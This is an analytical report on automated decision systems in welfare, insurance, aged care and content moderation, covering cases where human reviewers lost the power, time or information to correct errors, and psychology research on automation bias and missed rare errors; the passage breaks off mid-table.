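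The National Audit Office's press release gives a third number, "over 8000" eligible claimants suspended. This seems to be the 8,829 people HMRC found eligible after an enquiry. If so, it leaves out the 5,327 people cleared by the payroll check, who had also lost their payments.

Even accurate early totals would have misled people. In the corrected figures, 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, but by the end of February the share was 41%. People who still live in the UK and need the money tend to answer quickly, while people who have left may never answer. In January Marks told MPs that HMRC had confirmed only 5% of the group as non-compliant but expected the final figure to be between 30% and 50%, which turned out to be right.

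### What the late check saved, and what it cost

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year by finding 20,475 ineligible claims, but it found about 9,500, partly because it stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. The saving per ineligible claim was roughly £6,300, about as planned, so the shortfall came from finding fewer claims. The wrongful suspensions added nothing to the savings because HMRC had to pay back all the money it had withheld.

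The errors added work for HMRC, which handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants between August 2025 and February 2026. By April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. These figures are a poor guide to the harm, since claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything.

According to the Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, HMRC decided on 29 October to restore the payroll check and had applied it to every open case by 14 November, just 16 days later. It trained the new staff to do a simplified version, and where they found continuing UK employment, HMRC restarted and backdated the payments without asking the claimant for anything. The staff HMRC had could therefore do a rougher form of the check, but it seems that nobody had considered one in May.

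When HMRC resumed enquiries in March 2026, in small numbers at first, it again began with the payroll check. It also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded children born after the absence and Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. Most of that improvement comes from counting the cases differently. The new figure leaves out people whom the payroll check clears, and leaving them out of the first rollout's figure too raises it to 49%. The new rate may still rise as HMRC closes the cases of people who don't reply.

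HMRC now asks people about a match before it suspends their payments. When the match is wrong, most eligible people have to deal with a letter and some paperwork but don't lose money.

### A year's pay, divided by 26

HMRC's travel data were at least a reasonable place to start an enquiry. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much worse rule and removed a check that had protected people from it.

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depends on that fortnight's earnings. For many years, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the yearly totals that employers then gave the tax office, and an officer examined some of the cases where they disagreed. The officer could ask the recipient for payslips, and go to the employer if the recipient had none. This work was slow, at about 20,000 cases a year according to the Commonwealth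 Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). It was also necessary, because about 15% of the discrepancies were not debts, according to an internal finding.

From July 2016 an online system took over and asked recipients to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, sometimes for work they had done years before. If they did not reply, or could not find the payslips, the software spread the total evenly over the employment period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year.

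For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in total, then lose the job and spend the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. With rates simplified for the example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100.

| | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefit (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
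| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due after averaging | None | A$50 |

The software calculates that the person received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850. The true debt is zero, and both the person's reports and the tax office's total are correct. Any payslip would reveal the mistake by showing A$2,000 for a single fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same wage all year, so the method was worst for people with casual work or a few months between jobs, who make up much of the welfare population.

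The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet the following year did not mention the problem. Ministers had expected the scheme to save billions, but by the Royal Commission's figures it cost over half a billion dollars more than it saved.

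The removal of officers explains only part of this. The Royal Commission traces the scheme back to a stage in 2015, before the online system, when officers processed the cases by hand and applied averages themselves. They had sometimes done so before then too, when they could get no better information. The old process protected people when an officer obtained payslips, but an officer who averaged instead produced the same false debt as the software.

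The error rates before and after the change also can't be compared cleanly. The manual teams had chosen which discrepancies to pursue, while the online system was meant to deal with a far larger share of them. In early 2017 the department said that about 20% of the people it wrote to turned out to owe nothing. That is close to the earlier 15%, but it depended on people answering the letter and did not count those who failed to answer and received an averaged debt.

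In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. In September 2025, after evidence from the Royal Commission led to an appeal, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

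### Fraud findings by default in Michigan

Michigan is the only one of these cases with a count of errors both with and without staff involvement over the same period. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud. When employers' records conflicted with a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. A claimant who did not answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding that no employee had looked at. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, with interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

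According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the claimants alleged that the software spread earnings evenly across the weeks of a quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefit in March could appear to have hidden wages.

The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined the old ones. In an initial group of 22,427 automatic findings, 20,965 were wrong, or 93%. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results of the wider review:

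| | Fraud findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The error rate was about half as high where staff took part, but their involvement may not explain the whole difference. The agency did not assign cases at random, and a claimant who answered the questionnaire was presumably more likely to reach an employee than one who never saw it. Staff may therefore have had better evidence. "Some involvement" is also vague and could mean anything from a proper investigation to a few clicks. Because fraud requires intent, a claimant cleared of it might still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

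A 44% error rate is terrible for accusations of fraud, whatever explains the gap. Staff who started with cases the software had flagged, and used a form designed to confirm the fraud, still wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action by claimants whose money it had seized.

### Moderators go home

In March 2020, the pandemic forced the contractors who checked posts and videos for YouTube and Facebook out of their offices. Because the change was sudden and unrelated to the reviewers' performance, this case is closer to an experiment than the others. However, the companies' systems in 2020 were mostly learned models, and today's are better.

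YouTube normally used software to flag videos and people to decide on many of them. When it had fewer reviewers, it let the software remove more videos by itself. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, YouTube (2020) says it chose to take down more harmless videos rather than leave up more harmful ones, and accepted lower accuracy for subjects such as violent extremism and child safety.

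| YouTube videos | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

The reversal rate is a bit more informative than usual here because uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters. If similar people appealed each time, the doubling suggests that removals had become much less accurate. The true change could be larger, since YouTube mostly withheld the usual channel penalties when no person had reviewed the video, giving uploaders less reason to appeal. People may also have uploaded different kinds of videos during lockdown. In the following quarter, as reviewers began to return, removals fell to 7.9 million.

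Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the same months shows the opposite error, with more harmful material left up. The company acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-harm, down from 1.7 million the quarter before. On Instagram, which it owns, action against child nudity and sexual exploitation fell from about 1 million items to 479,000. Facebook said it relied heavily on people for this material. Reviewers also label new images so that software can find copies, so with fewer reviewers the software missed more too.

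Hate speech removals instead rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Facebook had just extended its detection software to more languages, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of having fewer reviewers. The company's appeal figures don't help either, because it often had too few staff to offer appeals.

Later changes at the same company show how much the number of errors depends on the software's settings. In January 2025 Facebook's owner, now called Meta, estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. It then greatly raised the level of confidence its systems needed to act on less serious violations. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half within a quarter, while bullying and violent content had become slightly more common. The drop in mistakes did not require a large number of new reviewers.

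### Missing reviewer or bad rule?

One way to estimate how many errors came from removing the review is to imagine restoring it and changing nothing else. For Child Benefit, an early payroll check might have prevented roughly 3,000 to 5,300 of the about 14,000 wrongful suspensions. Most of the others would have happened anyway, because the travel data were unreliable and HMRC stopped the money before asking families any questions. Asking first would probably have spared more families than the payroll check, and it needs no skilled staff at the start.

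Robodebt's errors came mostly from its rule. Averaging income was an unlawful basis for these debts whether a person or a computer did it, so a reviewer could have helped only by refusing to use it and finding the payslips. Michigan's wrong findings also came partly from its rule, since staff had handled nearly a quarter of them. YouTube is the closest to a case where the loss of reviewers alone caused the errors, though the company also chose how cautious the software should be.

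This division understates the effect of removing the reviewer because it treats the number of cases as fixed. A slow manual check limits how many people a bad rule can affect. Robodebt's predecessor handled about 20,000 cases a year, and the Ombudsman reports that the department planned about 783,000 for 2016–17. If 15% of discrepancies under each system were not debts, 3,000 people a year would be wrongly suspected under the earlier system and about 117,000 under Robodebt.

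## How do organisations take away a reviewer's power to correct?

HMRC kept officials reviewing every Child Benefit suspension, but its staffing decision left them without the payroll evidence. Other organisations have also kept reviewers but removed something they need to reach a different result.

| What the reviewer lacks | How this happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A manual or regulation tells staff to accept the result | Home care assessments in Australia |
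| An option in the software | The law allows discretion, but the process has no step for it | Jobseeker payments in Australia |
| Time | Reviewers sign decisions in bulk | Claim denials at the US insurer Cigna |
| A free hand | Managers judge staff by how closely they follow a prediction | Nursing home stays managed by naviHealth in the US |
| Information | Staff don't learn why the system flagged a case | Childcare benefits in the Netherlands |
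| Equal effort | Disagreeing takes a written explanation and agreeing doesn't | Immigration enforcement in the UK |

The Australian home care case has the most complete public record because internal papers, Senate hearings and an Ombudsman's investigation all covered it within a year.

### From an interview to a funding level

Since 1 November 2025, Australia's Support at Home programme has paid for nursing, personal care, cleaning and similar help so that older people can stay in their own homes. An assessor first interviews the person, which can take up to three hours in complex cases. About 24% of assessments happen by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an account of an April 2026 Senate hearing.

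The assessor enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated instruments, such as tests of mobility and memory. An algorithm then assigns the person to one of eight levels of ongoing funding, refers them to a smaller entry-level programme, or classifies them as ineligible. When the programme began, the eight levels ranged from about A$11,000 to about A$78,000 a year. A separate algorithm rates how urgent the case is, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

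*Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes three layers in the funding calculation. The first covers what the person can do, such as washing or walking. The second covers how well their current help meets their needs. For example, two people may be unable to shower alone, but only one has a daughter who helps every morning.

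The third layer covers "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help. Regression equations account for these factors by giving each one a weight estimated from data. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the equations, so a family with the Rules and a copy of the answers couldn't work out the level themselves.

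Assessors can also type notes into free-text boxes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the Senate hearing that the notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known. A fact that fits only in a note can therefore affect how someone spends their budget, but not its size.

### A review that assumed a person might decide

The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It then asked Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system.

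Taylor Fry examined the data but not the models built from them. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly setting anyone's funding. It thought such a period was prudent before full use. It described the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision as "an important consideration in our review and limitation of our opinion". Its work did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person.

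Some of the trial data were sparse. Fewer than 3% of participants, at most about 660 people per scale, had completed the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because assessors use those scales only when other answers indicate a need. If the equations use these scores, their weights are based on data from a small part of the trial. Assessors also seldom completed the cognition tests until the department reminded them partway through.

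The department prepared answers for assessors who doubted the algorithm, and cited the 22,000 assessments in them as a reason for confidence. But the outside review of those assessments did not cover the arrangement the department adopted. None of this shows that the algorithm gives bad results.

### The day before launch

On 31 October 2025 the department released a new edition of its assessment manual. In the accompanying message, it told assessors not to use the software's override function to change an ongoing home support level, for example from 3 to 4. They could still use it to recommend a place in a care home or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care.

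The department's legal reason was that the Rules set criteria for each level and, as it interpreted them, do not allow approval of a level that differs from the algorithm's result. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise any breaches of the guidance with the organisations that employ the assessors, as part of managing their contracts.

HelloCare (2026), a trade publication strongly critical of the tool, reports that assessors had earlier been told they could apply their clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. According to testimony at the Senate hearing, the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the manual changed.

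An official called an assessment delegate still makes the formal decision. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, if they could not change the result. Atkinson replied that the delegate was "a point of check and balance" who made sure the assessor had completed the tool properly. Department representatives could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

The delegate is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but can question only the answers used in the calculation. The nurses in Arkansas were in much the same position after 2016.

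### The case for a fixed result

The department had good reasons to limit discretion. Greg Pugh, another official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received very different packages, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20–25% of packages were approved at the highest of the four old levels, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Differences in age and health might explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. Funds are also limited, so an assessor who is generous to one person leaves less for someone else.

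Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may leave money unspent when they can't find a care worker.

Overrides also take staff time. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait was 53.5 days. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, claimed that an opposition bill to restore the override would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and make people wait around five months longer for care. Egan (2026) calls those claims unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

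Waits for funding have fallen under the new system. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) reports that medium-priority applicants were waiting 5–6 months by 30 June 2026, down from 8–9 months. But the government released 83,000 extra places in 2025–26, which would have shortened the queue under any method of assessment.

These arguments support controls on overrides better than they support a ban. The department's software already prompted assessors for a reason whenever they overrode a result, and the department planned to monitor how often this happened. It could have used the same records to find assessors who raised levels unusually often.

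Consistency is also worth less if the formula misjudges people's needs. According to a critique in Aged Care Insite, no study has tested how accurately integrated assessments predict the services people actually use or their outcomes. The critique adds that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and that these errors compound. Independent errors can partly cancel out, but the lack of outcome studies is a serious gap. The critique also suggests that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, even if it treats people consistently.

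### What the internal reviews can show

A person who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If the count runs to early June, requests rose from about 14 a month to about 140. Publicity about the algorithm may explain some of the increase.

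| | Reported in April 2026 | Reported for early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 (13%) | 132 (22%) |
| Decision upheld | Not reported | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | Not reported | 215 |
| No legal standing | Not reported | 102 |
| Outcome not explained | Not reported | 65 |

The department changed 59% of the 224 cases that it either upheld or changed. Critics of the tool could quote that figure and the department could quote 13%, but both are reversal rates, not the tool's error rate.

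A deeper problem with using these reviews to judge the formula is that internal reviewers presumably have to apply the same Rules as everyone else. If so, they can change a funding level when an answer was wrong, but not when the answers were right and the formula misjudged the person's needs. People who complained about the formula would lose, and their levels would count as correct in the statistics.

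### Changing the answers instead of the result

The government first made exceptions to the algorithm. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease because, Liao reports, the tool had repeatedly failed to identify quickly worsening cases as urgent. The pathway helped a group whose problem was already known and easy to name.

A broader change followed on 29 June. Until then, the software locked an assessment once the assessor had finalised it, even if someone noticed a mistake before the decision. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that, according to training materials, a delegate can send the assessment back for amendment. The assessor corrects the answers, the algorithm runs again, and the delegate can see both the old and new results.

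This restores some power. If an assessor forgot to record a fall, for example, the delegate can now have it added before the decision. But Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a "potential workaround" and not really a fix, because staff still can't reject a result when the answers are accurate.

It also gives assessors an incentive to adjust their answers. An assessor who thinks a level is too low can only review the answers, and many of these are judgements of degree about what a frail person can manage. Some assessors may shade them until the level looks right. The records would then make the client look sicker and the algorithm look accurate, which would hide the disagreement from anyone trying to improve the formula. If assessors could openly override the level and give a reason, the disagreement would stay on record.

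Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, had introduced the bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change a result they judged to be clinically wrong, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment. The Senate passed it in mid-2026, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. Egan reports that on the same day Rae promised a narrower route, in which a delegate could escalate a case to the head of the department, who could change the outcome. Rae expected only a "small number of people" to need it. In August, Labor, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, moved to shut down debate on the bill there.

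### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The law at the time gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. The public information also did not adequately explain how answers led to results.

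The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, plain-language explanations, and a way to seek review. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. The two statements are compatible, because staff with the equations could trace a result but people outside had not been given the equations. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use the information to reproduce results.

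The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one. Its findings therefore concern the fairness of the process, and don't show whether assessors would set better levels than the formula. The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and the assessments completed in 2024–25, which it had used to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao's report that the algorithm was "never trialled" probably refers to the final version, since there were 22,002 trial assessments.

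The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without accepting it and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

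The Senate is still examining the wider programme, and the terms of reference in the Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) also cover fees, prices and hardship. The committee issued an interim report in November 2026, but in early December assessors and delegates still had no power to set a different funding level.

### A discretion missing from the software

In the home care case, the department told staff in writing that they could not change the result. Officials can also have legal discretion that the software does not let them use.

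Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment payments who miss appointments or don't apply for enough jobs. From April 2022, an amended law allowed the decision-maker to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment for certain failures. The responsible agencies did not build this discretion into the automated process, so cancellations continued as before. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

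The process never required anyone to use judgement, so training staff to use it better would not have helped these people. The agencies paused this type of cancellation in July 2024, and the pause was still in force when the Ombudsman reported.

### Three hundred thousand denials in two months

Cigna's reviewers had the authority to approve a claim, but they may not have had time to look at it. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by the news organisation ProPublica, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) describe a system called PXDX. It checks the diagnosis on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the treatment acceptable. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system passes the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial.

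Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting fifty denials took ten seconds. Nobody can read a patient's file that quickly, so the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the match the software had already made.

Cigna disputes this. It says the system is simple sorting software for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review happens after treatment, so no one is refused care. Reviewing after treatment does reduce the harm, though patients can still be left with the bill. The speed may also be harmless if the list is right and the mismatch is all that matters. But speed is a serious problem when a patient has an unusual but valid reason for the treatment, because nobody opened the file that would contain it.

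Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. A judge at that stage assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't confirm them.

### Within 1% of the prediction

Staff can have the time and authority to disagree and still find it risky. The US company naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, managed care in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres for private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, compared each patient with past patients to estimate how long they would need to stay. It was a predictive model, not a hand-written rule, but the pressure on staff came from their managers' target and could have arisen with either.

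Ross and Herman (2023), of the health news site STAT, drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. They report that managers told staff in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and that the company tightened the target to 1% in 2023. For a predicted stay of 20 days, this reduced the allowed difference from about 14 hours to less than five. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target.

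A patient who catches an infection in the second week may need several more days, and a case manager who grants those days moves further from the target. The case manager may well know the prediction is wrong, so more information or training would not solve the problem.

UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide for planning care, and that doctors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria. A class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is also a reversal rate, the share of appealed denials that were overturned. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The evidence that the target existed comes from STAT's reporting, and the judge did not decide in the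 February ruling whether the target led to wrongful denials.

### A flag without a reason

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to score childcare benefit claims for risk and sent the highest-scoring claims to officials for manual review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why a claim had scored high.

Allegheny's call workers had no explanation for the scores either, but they had a specific question to answer, whether a child might be in danger. The Dutch official knew only that something about the claim was supposed to be wrong. If the official had known that the score was high because of a change in childcare hours, one phone call to the nursery might have cleared the parent. No document could rule out an unstated suspicion, so the natural response was to ask for more evidence and keep looking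 for a fault.

Reviewers who aren't shown the reason for a risk score also can't spot a bad one. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and an official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" on the screen could at least have objected. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

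The tax authority also demanded full repayment over small failings, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' contribution, and for years the courts accepted its strict reading of the law. Better information would not have prevented this part of the scandal. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

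### Reasons only for disagreeing

The smallest of these changes is to require a written explanation, in a box on the screen, only when an official rejects a recommendation. The UK Home Office does this with Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends which immigration enforcement cases officials should pursue and what to do next. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests and described them in *Automating the hostile environment* (2024).

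The Home Office says that an official reviews every recommendation, but the design can still push officials towards accepting them. Suppose an official has 60 cases to finish in a day and must spend five minutes explaining each rejection. Rejecting 12 recommendations would add an hour of work that accepting them would not. Managers can also examine the reasons for every rejection, but they have no reasons to examine when an official wrongly accepts a recommendation.

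Requiring written reasons for disagreement can reveal faults in a tool and discourage officials from rejecting recommendations out of prejudice or habit. Organisations could require reasons for acceptances too without losing those benefits. The documents show how the tool is set up but not how often officials disagree with it, so the size of the effect is unknown. Privacy International complained about the tool to the UK's data protection regulator in 2025.

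## Why do reviewers stop noticing errors?

Reviewers who have the authority, time and information to correct a decision can still fail to notice that it is wrong. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, first in cockpits and control rooms and later in hospitals and airport security. They have run far fewer experiments on benefit or insurance decisions, so most of the evidence comes from other jobs.

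### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to make two kinds of error. Approving the suspension of Dana's benefit because the system proposed it would be a commission error. Missing a real overpayment because the earnings match didn't flag it would be an omission error.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured both kinds with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

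| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time, although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at the gauge or map. They also missed about 40% of the events the aid did not announce, while students without the aid almost never missed those events.

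*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found that students without the automated aid did better on the 12 events where it failed, but students with the aid did better over all 100 events because it helped them with so many ordinary ones. The abstract's statement that people without the aid outperformed those who had it applies only to the 12 failures. If the students had kept responding to each kind of event in the same way, the aid would no longer have helped overall once it failed on about one event in five.

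The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may therefore achieve little if they still feel that checking is the system's job.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested some remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some were trained about automation bias, and some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. None of these remedies significantly reduced omission errors. The later journal article on the experiment reports that the training reduced commission errors. This difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check.

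These were students with nothing at stake, but specialists are also susceptible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked, using a standard scale. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
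|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

That is roughly 62%, 64% and 71% correct over the 40 X-rays. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have scored 70%. But every X-ray came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how the radiologists would have rated them without one. Some of the 12 with wrong suggestions might have been difficult anyway.

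Allegheny's call workers did not follow many of the wrong scores, perhaps because they had also heard the caller. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read, so if they disagreed with the AI, they had only their own judgement of the same image to rely on.

Many other experiments have found automation bias in pilots and doctors as well as students. The size of the effect varies a lot between tasks, so neither table shows what rate a benefit agency could expect.

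### Complacency

Researchers distinguish automation bias, the mistake itself, from complacency, which is how people come to check less. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and practice did not reliably remove it.

In the best-known experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, participants had to steer, manage fuel and monitor an automatic system that checked the engines, all at the same time. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Those with the constant system noticed about a third of its failures, while the others noticed about four-fifths. When people only had to monitor the engines, they had little trouble noticing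 failures.

Complacency is most likely when automation behaves consistently and the reviewer has other work to do. A fixed rule is about as consistent as automation gets, and a benefits official usually also has to write letters and answer the phone.

A reviewer with limited time should check a dependable source less often than an unreliable one, and will then miss some of its failures. A missed error therefore does not prove that the reviewer was careless. To prove carelessness, one would need to know how much checking was worth the time it took away from other work.

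### Errors that are rare

People are also bad at spotting things they seldom see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures loosely resembling baggage scans. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

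Fleck and Mitroff thought people might miss rare targets because they answer too hastily. They had 20 people look for tools among photographs of toys, birds and other objects, and half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without this key missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, evidently because they noticed many of the tools just after answering that there was none. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the same thing would happen to radiologists, who often spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

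In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 specialists. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the X-rays showed cancer. Six of the specialists later read just those 100 X-rays in a single session, so half of what they saw showed cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six readers missed an average of 12% in the single session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

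The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was a study, which may have made them look harder. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe the patients are real. The radiologists also raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), though this difference could be due to chance. Fewer false alarms would fit the idea that people want stronger evidence before they report something unusual. A reviewer of automated decisions with the same habit would make fewer corrections but also fewer wrongful changes.

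The low-prevalence effect is well replicated. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites findings for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, and describes the effect as stubborn. Its cause is less settled. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether their minds had been on the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of the analyses. This is a single study that relies on self-reports, and its "rare" targets still appeared in one search out of ten.

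Reviewers may also be more likely to miss the types of error that are rarest. In a smartphone game about airport security, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who often corrects mismatched names might overlook something rarer, such as a late payroll.

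If the effect carries over from pictures to case files, improving a system will make each remaining error harder to catch, though more errors won't necessarily get through. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about reviewing AI-written material, gives the number missed as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of items reviewed, p is the chance that an item is wrong and d is the chance that the reviewer detects an error. The example below uses miss rates from the mammography study only for illustration.

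| | Old system | Better system | Better system, five times the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 10 | 50 |
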